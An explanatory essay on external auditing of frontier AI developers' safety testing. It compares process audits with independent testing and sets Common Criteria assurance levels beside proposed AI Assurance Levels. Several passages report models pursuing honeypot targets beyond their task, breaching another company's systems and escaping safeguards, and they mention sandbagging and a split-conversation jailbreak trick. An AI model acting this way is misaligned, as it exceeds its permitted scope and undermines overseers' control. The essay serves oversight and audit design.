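# Should external AI auditors check developers' own safety tests or run their own?

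## Two ways to audit a frontier AI developer's safety tests

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test each new model for dangers before releasing it, and they run most of these tests themselves. An outside auditor has two ways to find out whether the results can be trusted. In a process audit, the auditor checks whether the developer's tests find what they should and whether the developer properly fixes the flaws that turn up. In independent testing, the auditor designs tests and runs them on the model. The choice became practical in December 2026. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

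### What developers test, and what they do with the results

Developers look for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards and bad conduct by the model itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published while preparing to release a model called Astra, has an example of each.

OpenAI measured Astra's skill at cyberattacks with ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. A perfect score can mean that the answers were in the model's training data, so OpenAI built another set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on them. In tests led by human experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the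 host computer.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from misusing such a capability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. People inside and outside the company also red-teamed the system, which means they tried to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses.

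A model can also misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment that contained "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, pursued those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Developers decide how to act on findings like these using a safety framework, a set of published rules for which risks the company tests and what it does about the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes two stages in a typical framework. The developer first assesses whether the model crosses a capability threshold that the framework links to severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity,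 the first of its models to do so. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and then judged them sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. It commits the company to publishing Risk Reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports.

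### Why outsiders want a check

OpenAI set the threshold for Astra, picked the benchmarks, and decided that the safeguards were good enough. A reader of Astra's 91.5% refusal rate would want to know how hard the attackers tried, what counted as a refusal, and which jailbreaks the set contained, because almost any model would score well against outdated ones.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad news. They accept that much of this detail is confidential for good reason, so they propose letting independent experts see it and publish conclusions that everyone else can rely on. The alternative is to trust companies "grading their own homework", which they think has gone badly in many other industries.

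Accidents have added to the pressure. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, and that frontier developers in general faced closer scrutiny because their models had escaped safeguards during testing. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations then signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter calling on every frontier company to let independent evaluators assess its systems and practices.

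### An invented example

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get prohibited help from its new model succeed, and that its internal red team has logged 40 flaws, each a different way around the safeguards.

Neither number means much alone. The rate depends on who made the attempts and how skilled they were. Even an accurate rate can understate the risk, because a real attacker may try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100 chance of success, somebody who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The 40 flaws might be nearly all there are or a small part of several hundred, since a long list can result from thorough testing or from a model with many flaws.

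A process auditor would take these claims to the developer's records and staff. An independent tester would take them to the model.

### From reading the tests to running new ones

Most real audits fall somewhere between those two. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions that outside assessors can serve, which are useful for describing these audits. Confirmation means examining how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

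Confirmation comes in three kinds, which can catch different problems. In a methodology review, experts study the design of the tests and ask whether they measure the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. These reviewers don't run the tests, so they can't catch errors that appear only when someone does. In a holistic review, experts follow the developer's reasoning from the test results to the decision that the model is safe enough. They look for faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But they rely on documents that describe safeguards as the developer intended them, and the working system may differ.

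In replication, the most hands-on kind of check, the assessor reruns the developer's tests, often only those whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. This can expose a biased scoring method or a result that changes with slight rewording of the prompt. But it requires a lot of computing power, a nearly identical version of the model, and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which developers may not be willing to share. And because the tests are still the developer's, rerunning a badly designed one will produce the same wrong result.

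To check robustness, the assessor either chooses its own way of measuring a risk, which the Forum calls open-ended assessment, or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user might. The results depend heavily on the assessor's skill, and even expert teams can miss a novel attack. The table applies each kind of check to the invented example.

| Kind of check | Whose tests | What the auditor would do |
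|---|---|---|
| Methodology review | The developer's, on paper | Study how the red team chose its attempts and decided which ones had succeeded |
| Holistic review | The developer's, on paper | Judge whether a rate below 1 in 100, with 40 known flaws, justifies release |
| Replication | The developer's, run again | Repeat the red team's attempts on the same model and compare the success rates |
| Open-ended assessment | The auditor's | Measure prohibited help in a different way and see whether the claim still holds |
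| Adversarial testing | The auditor's | Attack the safeguards and see whether the attacks that work are among the 40 |

Supplementation is not in the table because it is hardly an audit. The outside expert's work becomes part of the developer's own testing, which someone still has to check.

Developers' own categories fit this fairly well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three forms of outside assessment. Independent evaluations, in which outside laboratories apply their own methods to early versions of a model, serve robustness. Methodology reviews serve confirmation; OpenAI used one for its open-weight gpt-oss models, where few outsiders could have repeated the experiments. In the third form, subject-matter experts probe the model. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answers any request, however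 harmful, and to score how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The specialists chose the scenarios, but OpenAI included their scores in its own assessment, so this form is closest to supplementation.

More recent plans openly combine the two approaches. In September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants them to assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues likewise define an audit as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices. They grade audits by AI Assurance Level, from 1 to 4, with higher levels meaning that the auditor takes less on trust. Common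 Criteria, the international standard for certifying the security of IT products, has a comparable scale.

Two pilots that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 mix process audits with independent testing. Both are embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. They may read selected tests, transcripts of past runs and safety-case documents, though Transluce says its access falls well short of an employee's. This is mostly a process audit, but Transluce may also run some of its own evaluations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes something nearer to independent testing. Six evaluators from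 Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Part of their job, however, is to find out whether training rewards such behaviour and whether evaluations can bring it out, which are questions about OpenAI's process.

### The case for process audits

Developers are better placed to test their models because they own the computing power, can reach every version of the model, and know how they built it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made a similar point in *Independent Evaluations* (March 2024), which found internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones. The comments it cited came from four business associations and a software company, none of them neutral, but developers do have better access. If the best evidence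 is inside the company, an auditor may learn more by examining it closely than by producing weaker evidence outside. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) suggests that internal assessments could be one of the main things independent evaluators verify.

Qualified testers are also scarce. They must be able to draw out a model's full abilities and also know a field such as biology or offensive security, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that few people combine the two. Setup errors are another hazard. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into a real website during an outside partner's test, because a misconfigured environment had left them connected to the internet.

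Tests of the finished model also miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a check shortly before release could not have caught it. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, and prompting the final version cannot reveal that. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside companies, not that they should stop testing. Still, its argument counts against any audit that only tests the finished model, and so does the speed of change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company alters its systems. Unlike a test result, a finding that the developer tests well may still apply to the next version.

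### The case for independent testing

A developer has reason to test its own product gently, because hard testing may turn up grounds for delaying it, as happened with Astra. NTIA noted that companies evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, and one of its commenters called self-certification of software "a clear conflict of interest".

Test results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. There is always more to try, and a team under deadline that stops a little early can get a reassuring result in good faith. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that the software set-up around a model can change key aspects of its performance. In 2025 it had already given protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outside assessors.

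A reviewer also misses what the developer overlooked. In the invented example, the red team might not have thought of splitting a forbidden request across several separate conversations. The records of the 40 flaws could be impeccable, and an auditor could rerun every logged attempt and get the same rate, but the claim would still be false for anyone who used that trick.

A defender of process audits can fairly reply that a methodology review includes looking for gaps in coverage, and that a competent reviewer would ask about a trick other people already use. The blind spots that survive a good review are then the ones nobody involved has thought of. Those are found when somebody with different ideas spends time attacking the model, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria as well as validate the ones a company has chosen. Anthropic's bug bounty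 programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, provide some indirect evidence that such outsiders still matter. In its July 2026 policy, the company set itself the goal of having an internal red team that finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in those programmes combined. It would have had little reason to set that goal if it were already sure of beating them.

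## How graded assurance levels divide testing between maker and auditor

Like AI developers, makers of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems test their own products, and buyers want somebody else to check. For these products, Common Criteria divides the testing between the maker and an outside laboratory according to the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) the maker is aiming for, from EAL1 to EAL7.

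The current text dates from November 2022. According to Common Criteria's *Publications* page, the previous version can be used only for evaluations that began by 30 June 2024. In May 2026 the standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a new edition of the part that contains the testing requirements, but ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) lists only revised terminology and one missing requirement about formal models as the main changes.

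### From security target to certificate

An evaluation starts with the security target, a document in which the developer lists the product's security functions. From EAL2 upwards, the developer also has to derive these functions from the threats the product faces and the conditions it will run in. A firewall's security target, for example, might claim that the firewall blocks any traffic that breaks the administrator's rules, and that nobody can alter its log without a password. It might also assume that only authorised staff can physically reach the machine.

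The laboratory examines the target of evaluation, which is the product in the exact configuration that the security target describes. This configuration may exclude some of the product's features. If the firewall has a remote-access feature that the security target leaves out, the certificate will not cover that feature.

The developer then hires a laboratory. Makers cannot certify their own products, according to UT Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of undated lecture slides. The laboratory must be independent and accredited, and Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* says it specialises in a particular class of product. A certifying body supervises the laboratory. In the Dutch scheme, according to Bureau Veritas' *Common Criteria*, this body approves the security target, monitors the evaluation, reviews the laboratory's reports and decides whether to grant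 the certificate. Developers seek certification because member countries recognise each other's certificates, so one evaluation gives access to many markets, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria*. Secura says this worldwide recognition extends only up to EAL2.

### The maker's tests

Under the requirements labelled ATE_FUN, the developer must hand over the plans, expected results and actual results of its functional tests, which check that each security function works. Laboratories follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), under which the evaluator checks that the plans are detailed enough for someone else to repeat each test and that the developer tested the version up for certification.

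A stricter form, ATE_FUN.2, requires the developer to justify the order of its tests, because a convenient order can hide a fault. The manual's example is a random number generator that needs initialising before its numbers are safe to use. If every test initialises the generator first, no test shows what happens when an attacker triggers it before initialisation.

ATE_COV concerns how much of the product the tests cover. The developer matches its tests to the functional specification, a document describing the interfaces through which people and other programs reach the security functions. Under ATE_COV.1, the developer only has to show accurately which interfaces it tested, and may leave gaps. If the gaps are large, the evaluator should do more testing. ATE_COV.2 requires tests for every interface. ATE_COV.3 requires complete tests of every interface, including each value at which the product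 should behave differently. For example, if one field of a command holds the length of the data that follows, the developer can test a few typical lengths but must also test special cases such as zero and the maximum.

ATE_DPT covers depth, or how far inside the product the tests reach. ATE_DPT.1 requires tests of the main subsystems and their interactions. ATE_DPT.3 extends this to every module within those subsystems. ATE_DPT.4 also requires evidence that the product's behavior matches its implementation, such as the source code.

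### The laboratory's tests

ATE_IND covers the evaluator's own testing. In ATE_IND.1, the evaluator designs and runs its own tests without using the developer's. In ATE_IND.2, which most assurance levels use, it reruns a sample of the developer's tests and then adds new ones. In ATE_IND.3, it reruns all of the developer's tests and also runs its own.

In an ATE_IND.2 evaluation of the firewall, the evaluator would first confirm that the firewall matches the security target and is properly installed. The developer has to supply equipment equivalent to what it used for its own tests, since different equipment could change the results.

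Next, the evaluator picks some of the developer's tests, perhaps at random, and runs them. If a result differs from the expected one, the developer has to explain or resolve the difference. If the explanation is unconvincing, the evaluator has less confidence in all the developer's results and may need to run more of the developer's tests. The developer may have to correct the firewall or the test, or the evaluator may have to write new tests.

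The evaluator then devises its own tests, using what it has learned from the developer's. It can run more tests of the same kind with different values, or test the same interface in a different way. If the firewall's maker sent forbidden traffic one packet at a time, the evaluator might send thousands at once. The Common Criteria manual suggests concentrating on interfaces that matter most for security, that are complex, or that the developer tested lightly, and on innovative features that figure strongly in the marketing. Most interfaces should get at least one test. The evaluator records each test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, but is free to improvise when the product does something unexpected.

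ATE_IND.2 therefore includes replication, but reviewing the developer's tests also helps the laboratory find new faults, because the test plans show where the developer's testing was weak.

All of these tests check whether the security functions work as described. A separate set of requirements, AVA_VAN, covers whether an attacker can bypass them. Under AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator searches public sources for weaknesses that might affect the product and tries to exploit them. Under AVA_VAN.2, it also reads the developer's design documents and guesses where weaknesses might be. It ranks these guesses by how likely the weakness is to exist, how hard it would be to exploit and how much control an attacker would gain, and uses the ranking to direct its attacks. The three higher grades, AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, require more thorough analysis and assume stronger attackers.

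Common Criteria rates an attacker's strength as "attack potential", from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. The rating depends on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. A product passes if it resists attackers of the strength specified for its assurance level. If the evaluator finds a weakness that only a stronger attacker could exploit, the evaluator records it as a "residual vulnerability" and the product still passes.

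### What changes from EAL1 to EAL7

An EAL is a package of these requirements, along with others on matters such as design documents and secure delivery. The table summarises the packages as Common Criteria (2022) defines them.

| Level | Design evidence the laboratory studies | Developer's tests | Laboratory's tests | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic interface specification and user guides | None required | Its own only | Basic |
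| EAL2 | Adds a basic design | Documented tests, possibly with gaps | A sample of the developer's, plus its own | Basic |
| EAL3 | Adds an architectural design | Every interface and the main subsystems | As EAL2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Adds a modular design and part of the implementation | As EAL3 | As EAL2 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Adds a semi-formal design | Every interface and every module | As EAL2 | Moderate |
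| EAL6 | Adds a formal model of some security policies | Complete tests of every interface, in a justified order | As EAL2 | High |
| EAL7 | Adds a formal high-level design | As EAL6, plus tests against the implementation | All of the developer's, plus its own | High |

A developer can add requirements to a level, and the result is usually written with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". A common addition is flaw remediation, meaning procedures for receiving reports of flaws, fixing them and telling users.

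Published costs are old or come from companies with something to sell. UT Austin's slides give $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months for EAL2, and $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years for EAL4. These figures are probably out of date, since the slides describe mutual recognition up to EAL4 rather than EAL2. Current timetables are shorter. In its *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects laboratories to finish within six months after it accepts a product as under evaluation. CCLab's advertisement *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months*, which appeared after new EU rules took effect in February 2025, presumably describes a best case.

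The effort of building the product also limits which levels are practical. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level that a maker is likely to find economical for an existing product line. The maker of an EAL5 product has probably aimed for that level since the design stage. EAL7 suits only products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive mathematical analysis.

Common Criteria requires the laboratory to run independent tests at every level. From EAL2 up, the developer must also test the product, and the laboratory checks those tests. Higher levels require more of both the developer and the laboratory, though not always at the same step. Going from EAL2 to EAL3 mostly adds to the developer's testing. From EAL3 to EAL4 the testing requirements stay the same, but the laboratory has to attack the product harder and gets to see some of the implementation. At EAL7 the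 developer tests down to the implementation, and the laboratory repeats all of those tests.

The scale reflects what the government agencies behind Common Criteria think deserves more confidence, which doesn't prove that a combination finds more flaws for the same money. The agencies made EAL1 cheap so that a laboratory could do it without the developer's help. A highly skilled team with a large budget and no access to the maker's records might well find more flaws than a routine EAL2 evaluation. But the agencies' reasoning seems right, because the same team would do better still if it could read the design and the old test results first.

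### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The scale draws on financial auditing, where reviewers distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and its top end draws on the verification of arms control treaties. The costs in the table are the group's rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What it still takes on trust |
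|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model from the outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Samples of logs and training data, safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it |
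| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, system, record or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

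At AAL-1 the auditor studies one AI system by running its own tests for dangerous capabilities, doing limited red-teaming, reading the documents it receives and interviewing key staff. This can reveal obvious safeguard failures and dangerous capabilities that show up under standard test methods. It will probably miss capabilities that require skilled elicitation, and it can't establish whether the company does what its documents describe. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not count this as an audit.

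AAL-2 looks more like ATE_IND.2. The auditor reproduces a sample of the developer's evaluations to confirm that the developer ran them as described, and does its own extensive red-teaming. It checks for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it could, and verifies that the model under audit is the one customers use. It also compares written policy with what staff say happens in practice. An auditor with this access can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run or a careful fraud.

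AAL-3 covers the whole company. Auditors review decisions about training and release as the company makes them, and the certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company, or the state behind it, is trying hard to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision using AAL-4 to verify, for example, an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

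They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, which for them includes systems up to a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest this group could be companies that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the state of the art.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors worked out how to protect trade secrets and standardise their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

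One obstacle is that an auditor can't rule out a secret training run without knowing what the company's chips were doing, and nobody yet has a reliable way to track this across a whole company. Another is giving outsiders full access to a model without making it easier to steal. Secure hardware could let an auditor test a model while neither side sees the other's secrets. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. There is also no agreement on how large a change to a model should invalidate an audit, which matters a great deal for a certificate meant to lapse automatically.

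At AAL-4, auditors would also have to verify the chips, partly by taking samples apart to look for tampering, and would probably need a government's help to gain access and legitimacy.

The pilots that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 fall well short of AAL-3. Transluce will see the kind of evidence an AAL-2 auditor uses, but it has only six weeks, and AAL-2 calls for months. Apollo has enough time, but its pilot covers OpenAI's practices less broadly than an AAL-2 audit would.

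### What a high grade means

An EAL describes how thoroughly a laboratory checked a product against its security target. The developer writes that target, so a product with modest claims can earn a high grade. The firewall from earlier might reach EAL4 even though its remote-access feature, which the security target omits, has a serious vulnerability. The target might also assume that only authorised staff can reach the machine. The evaluator may then set aside attacks that require opening the case, which makes the certificate of little use to a buyer who keeps the machine in a public corridor. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security therefore warns buyers not to judge a product's risk by its evaluation alone.

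An AAL grades the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, not the developer's safety. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A headline announcing that a developer had "achieved AAL-2" would leave out what the auditor found.

The scales also differ in whom they guard against. At higher EALs the laboratory plays a stronger outside attacker, while at higher AALs the auditor prepares for a more dishonest developer. Each scale leaves out something the other covers. The AALs do not specify how capable the auditor's red team has to be, so two AAL-2 audits could test the same safeguards very differently. An EAL evaluation covers a product the maker submits, and the laboratory does not have to find out what else the company has built. An AI audit needs to deal with both problems, since a jailbreak can come from any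 user and the riskiest model may be one that the company uses only internally.

Common Criteria's testing requirements would need adapting for language models. Its evaluators compare the product with a specification of how each interface should behave, but a chatbot's main interface accepts any text, and nobody can specify the correct response to every prompt. Under the manual, a repeated test should also give the same overall result, while a language model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Standards writers are working on this. CCUF (2026), a forum of Common Criteria users, lists a new ISO/IEC project to extend the standard to AI functions and another on applying attack potential to deep learning.

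### The invented example on both scales

Both scales can be applied to the invented developer, which claims a success rate below 1 in 100 and has logged 40 flaws. In an evaluation modelled on EAL1, the laboratory would run published jailbreaks and some of its own tests on the released model. It would not see the developer's log of flaws or learn how the developer arrived at its rate.

At EAL2 the laboratory would get the red team's records and rerun a sample. Because the model's answers vary, the laboratory would have to compare rates instead of individual results. Suppose the developer logged 2,000 attempts, of which 15 succeeded, a rate of 0.75%. The laboratory reruns 300 of them, picked at random. If each attempt really has a 0.75% chance of success, there is about a 97% chance that five or fewer will succeed. Nine or more successes would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such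 samples, so the developer would have to explain the difference. It may, for example, have tested with a filter that the released version lacks.

Reading the design might lead the laboratory to discover the trick of splitting a forbidden request across several conversations. Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests would not reveal it. If the documents show that the misuse filter examines each conversation separately, an evaluator looking for weaknesses under AVA_VAN.2 has good reason to try the trick. An outsider without the documents could also think of it, but would have less reason to try it before many other ideas.

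At EAL3, the developer would have to show tests for every interface. For a model, this might mean every way of reaching it, such as typed messages, uploaded files and connected tools. It would be sensible to test each of these with every kind of prohibited help, and a table of the tests would make any missing combination obvious. At EAL4 and above, the laboratory would also attack the model with more time and expertise. But the developer could still limit its security target to blocking requests made within a single conversation. The model could then pass at any level even if users could get prohibited help by splitting a request across conversations.

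An AAL-1 auditor would run its own attacks for a few weeks and largely accept the developer's account of its testing. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list of 40 flaws with samples of the original test logs. It might find that the published rate was the best of five runs, or that the red team had found a forty-first flaw and left it off the list. If the developer had hidden the logs of the four worse runs, an AAL-2 auditor could miss them, but an AAL-3 auditor would have a good chance of finding them.

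## Why Common Criteria certificates were called paperwork

By 2007 both sellers and security experts were complaining about Common Criteria. The United States required evaluated products on government networks that carried sensitive information, so companies had to take part even if they saw no benefit. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the software company Symantec, said his colleagues were "just going through the motions". Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, said, "You are not testing the product at all. You are testing the paperwork."

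A process audit of an AI developer also involves a lot of reading, so it could go wrong in the same way.

### Did evaluators examine the software?

The article supported Paller. It said that EAL1 to EAL4 require evaluation only of the development process and its documents, not of the software. Of the 186 certified products it listed, 181 were at those levels. If the claim was right, almost all of the listed products could have been certified without anyone evaluating the software.

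The rules required laboratories to do more than review paperwork. The blog post *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) quotes the evaluators' manual of the time, which already required the laboratory to read some code at EAL4 as well as test the product. The evaluator decided how much code to read, and had to read more if the first sample raised concerns. Even at EAL1, the laboratory had to run its own tests.

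Paller still had a point about the code. Laboratories did not have to examine any code for products evaluated below EAL4, which made up 128 of the 186. At EAL4, the sample they examined could be a very small part of the code. The blog post cites an estimate of 60 million lines for Windows 2000, so an evaluator who read 600,000 lines would have covered 1% of it.

### A true certificate for Windows 2000

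In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. Microsoft promoted the certificate heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The best-known response was *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by Jonathan Shapiro, who studied operating systems at Johns Hopkins University. He accepted that the certificate was true and asked what exactly it covered.

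Microsoft had chosen to meet the Controlled Access Protection Profile. A protection profile is a standard set of security requirements for one type of product, which a developer can adopt in its security target. This one assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach security. It was not meant to stop determined attackers with money, and it did not fully protect against malicious developers or administrators. Because of these limits, Shapiro advised buyers not to connect the computer to the internet or use email, and to install software only if they trusted its developer completely.

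Most buyers wanted to do all of these things, so they learned very little from the certificate. A more thorough evaluation would only have made them more certain that Windows met inadequate requirements.

Shapiro had a competing interest because he was working on an operating system that he expected to reach EAL7. Like Paller, he wrongly wrote that EAL4 does not require anyone to examine the software. The blog post corrects that error but largely agrees with him about the profile, which derived from US Defense Department criteria of 1985. In defence, it argues that nobody had claimed the profile was enough for the internet, and that buyers should read the security target.

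That is a lot to ask when the profile's own wording could mislead, since it described itself as suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. In the mailing-list post *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) blamed this wording on "grade inflation" by a Common Criteria community afraid of making assurance look impossibly difficult.

Shapiro conceded that Microsoft had used the most complete standard profile available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix-type systems such as Linux were no better in this respect.

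### Gaps in the standard

Shapiro argued from one product. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, examined the text of the standard's 2009 edition. They rewrote it as an argument for the conclusion its users want to draw, that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk, with the standard's requirements as the supporting claims and evidence. Graydon then searched the argument for unstated assumptions, vague terms, and evidence that developers could reasonably provide but were not required to.

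He logged 173 issues and discarded 52, mostly because they came from his reconstruction rather than the standard. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 other problems, mainly vague wording.

Some of these issues show how a document could satisfy the rules without making the product safer:

- From EAL3 to EAL5, the developer had to show that it had tested every interface, but the standard did not define "tested". The evaluators' manual required only that each interface appear in the coverage analysis and be matched to tests.
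- The standard never asked how much of the code the tests had exercised. Aviation software has to meet targets for this, and tools for measuring it are easy to get.
- The developer had to explain its choice of assurance requirements. The manual accepted any explanation that did not obviously contradict the rest of the security target.

The total of 121 counts a vague word and a missing test as one issue each, so it doesn't measure how bad the standard was. Graydon did the analysis alone, had no particular expertise in software security, and left out the manual, which clarifies some of the standard's terms. Graydon and Kelly acknowledge that experienced evaluators might apply the standard well despite its flaws. Their review shows how a poor evaluation could still meet the standard, but not how many evaluations were poor.

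### Do stricter evaluations go with fewer flaws?

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) looked at what happened to certified products. They collected the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws. In a hand-checked sample of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

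The software found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the software could link only 684 certificates to the database's product records. Smart card makers seldom report flaws to the database, so the researchers left smart cards out of their statistics.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, and the certification documents do not show whether the developer had patched them.

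The researchers then tested whether products that had met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means stricter requirements went with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
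|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Coverage of the developer's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| The laboratory's independent tests | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| The laboratory's vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Flaw remediation | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with higher EALs had about as many known flaws as the rest, but the flaws were somewhat less severe. This is modest evidence that certificates were more than paperwork, though products that seek EAL2 and EAL5 are often different kinds of product, with different kinds of flaws. The positive figures for flaw remediation need not mean that it does harm, because a developer that handles reports well may publish more of its flaws.

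The table does not show whether checking the developer's tests is better than running new ones. Both correlations with severity are about the same size, and a higher EAL raises many requirements at once, so the data cannot separate their effects.

### Two flaws in certified chips

Secure chips in passports, bank cards and login devices are designed to protect a secret key even from someone holding the chip. They go through some of the toughest Common Criteria evaluations, yet two serious flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon went unnoticed for years.

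*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported a fault in how Infineon's software generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, and Infineon's primes had a pattern that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one without touching the chip. The computing cost for a 2,048-bit key was about $20,000 to $40,000. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there could be hundreds of times more.

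The flaw had been present in products certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the function, and that certification revealed no mathematical weakness. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16, though a reference does not prove that a product used the faulty function.

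Estonia's identity cards contained the chips. According to Janovsky and colleagues, an incident report had gone to every EU member in June 2017, but it named other products and was too vague for the Estonian government to realise that its cards were affected. The government found out in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

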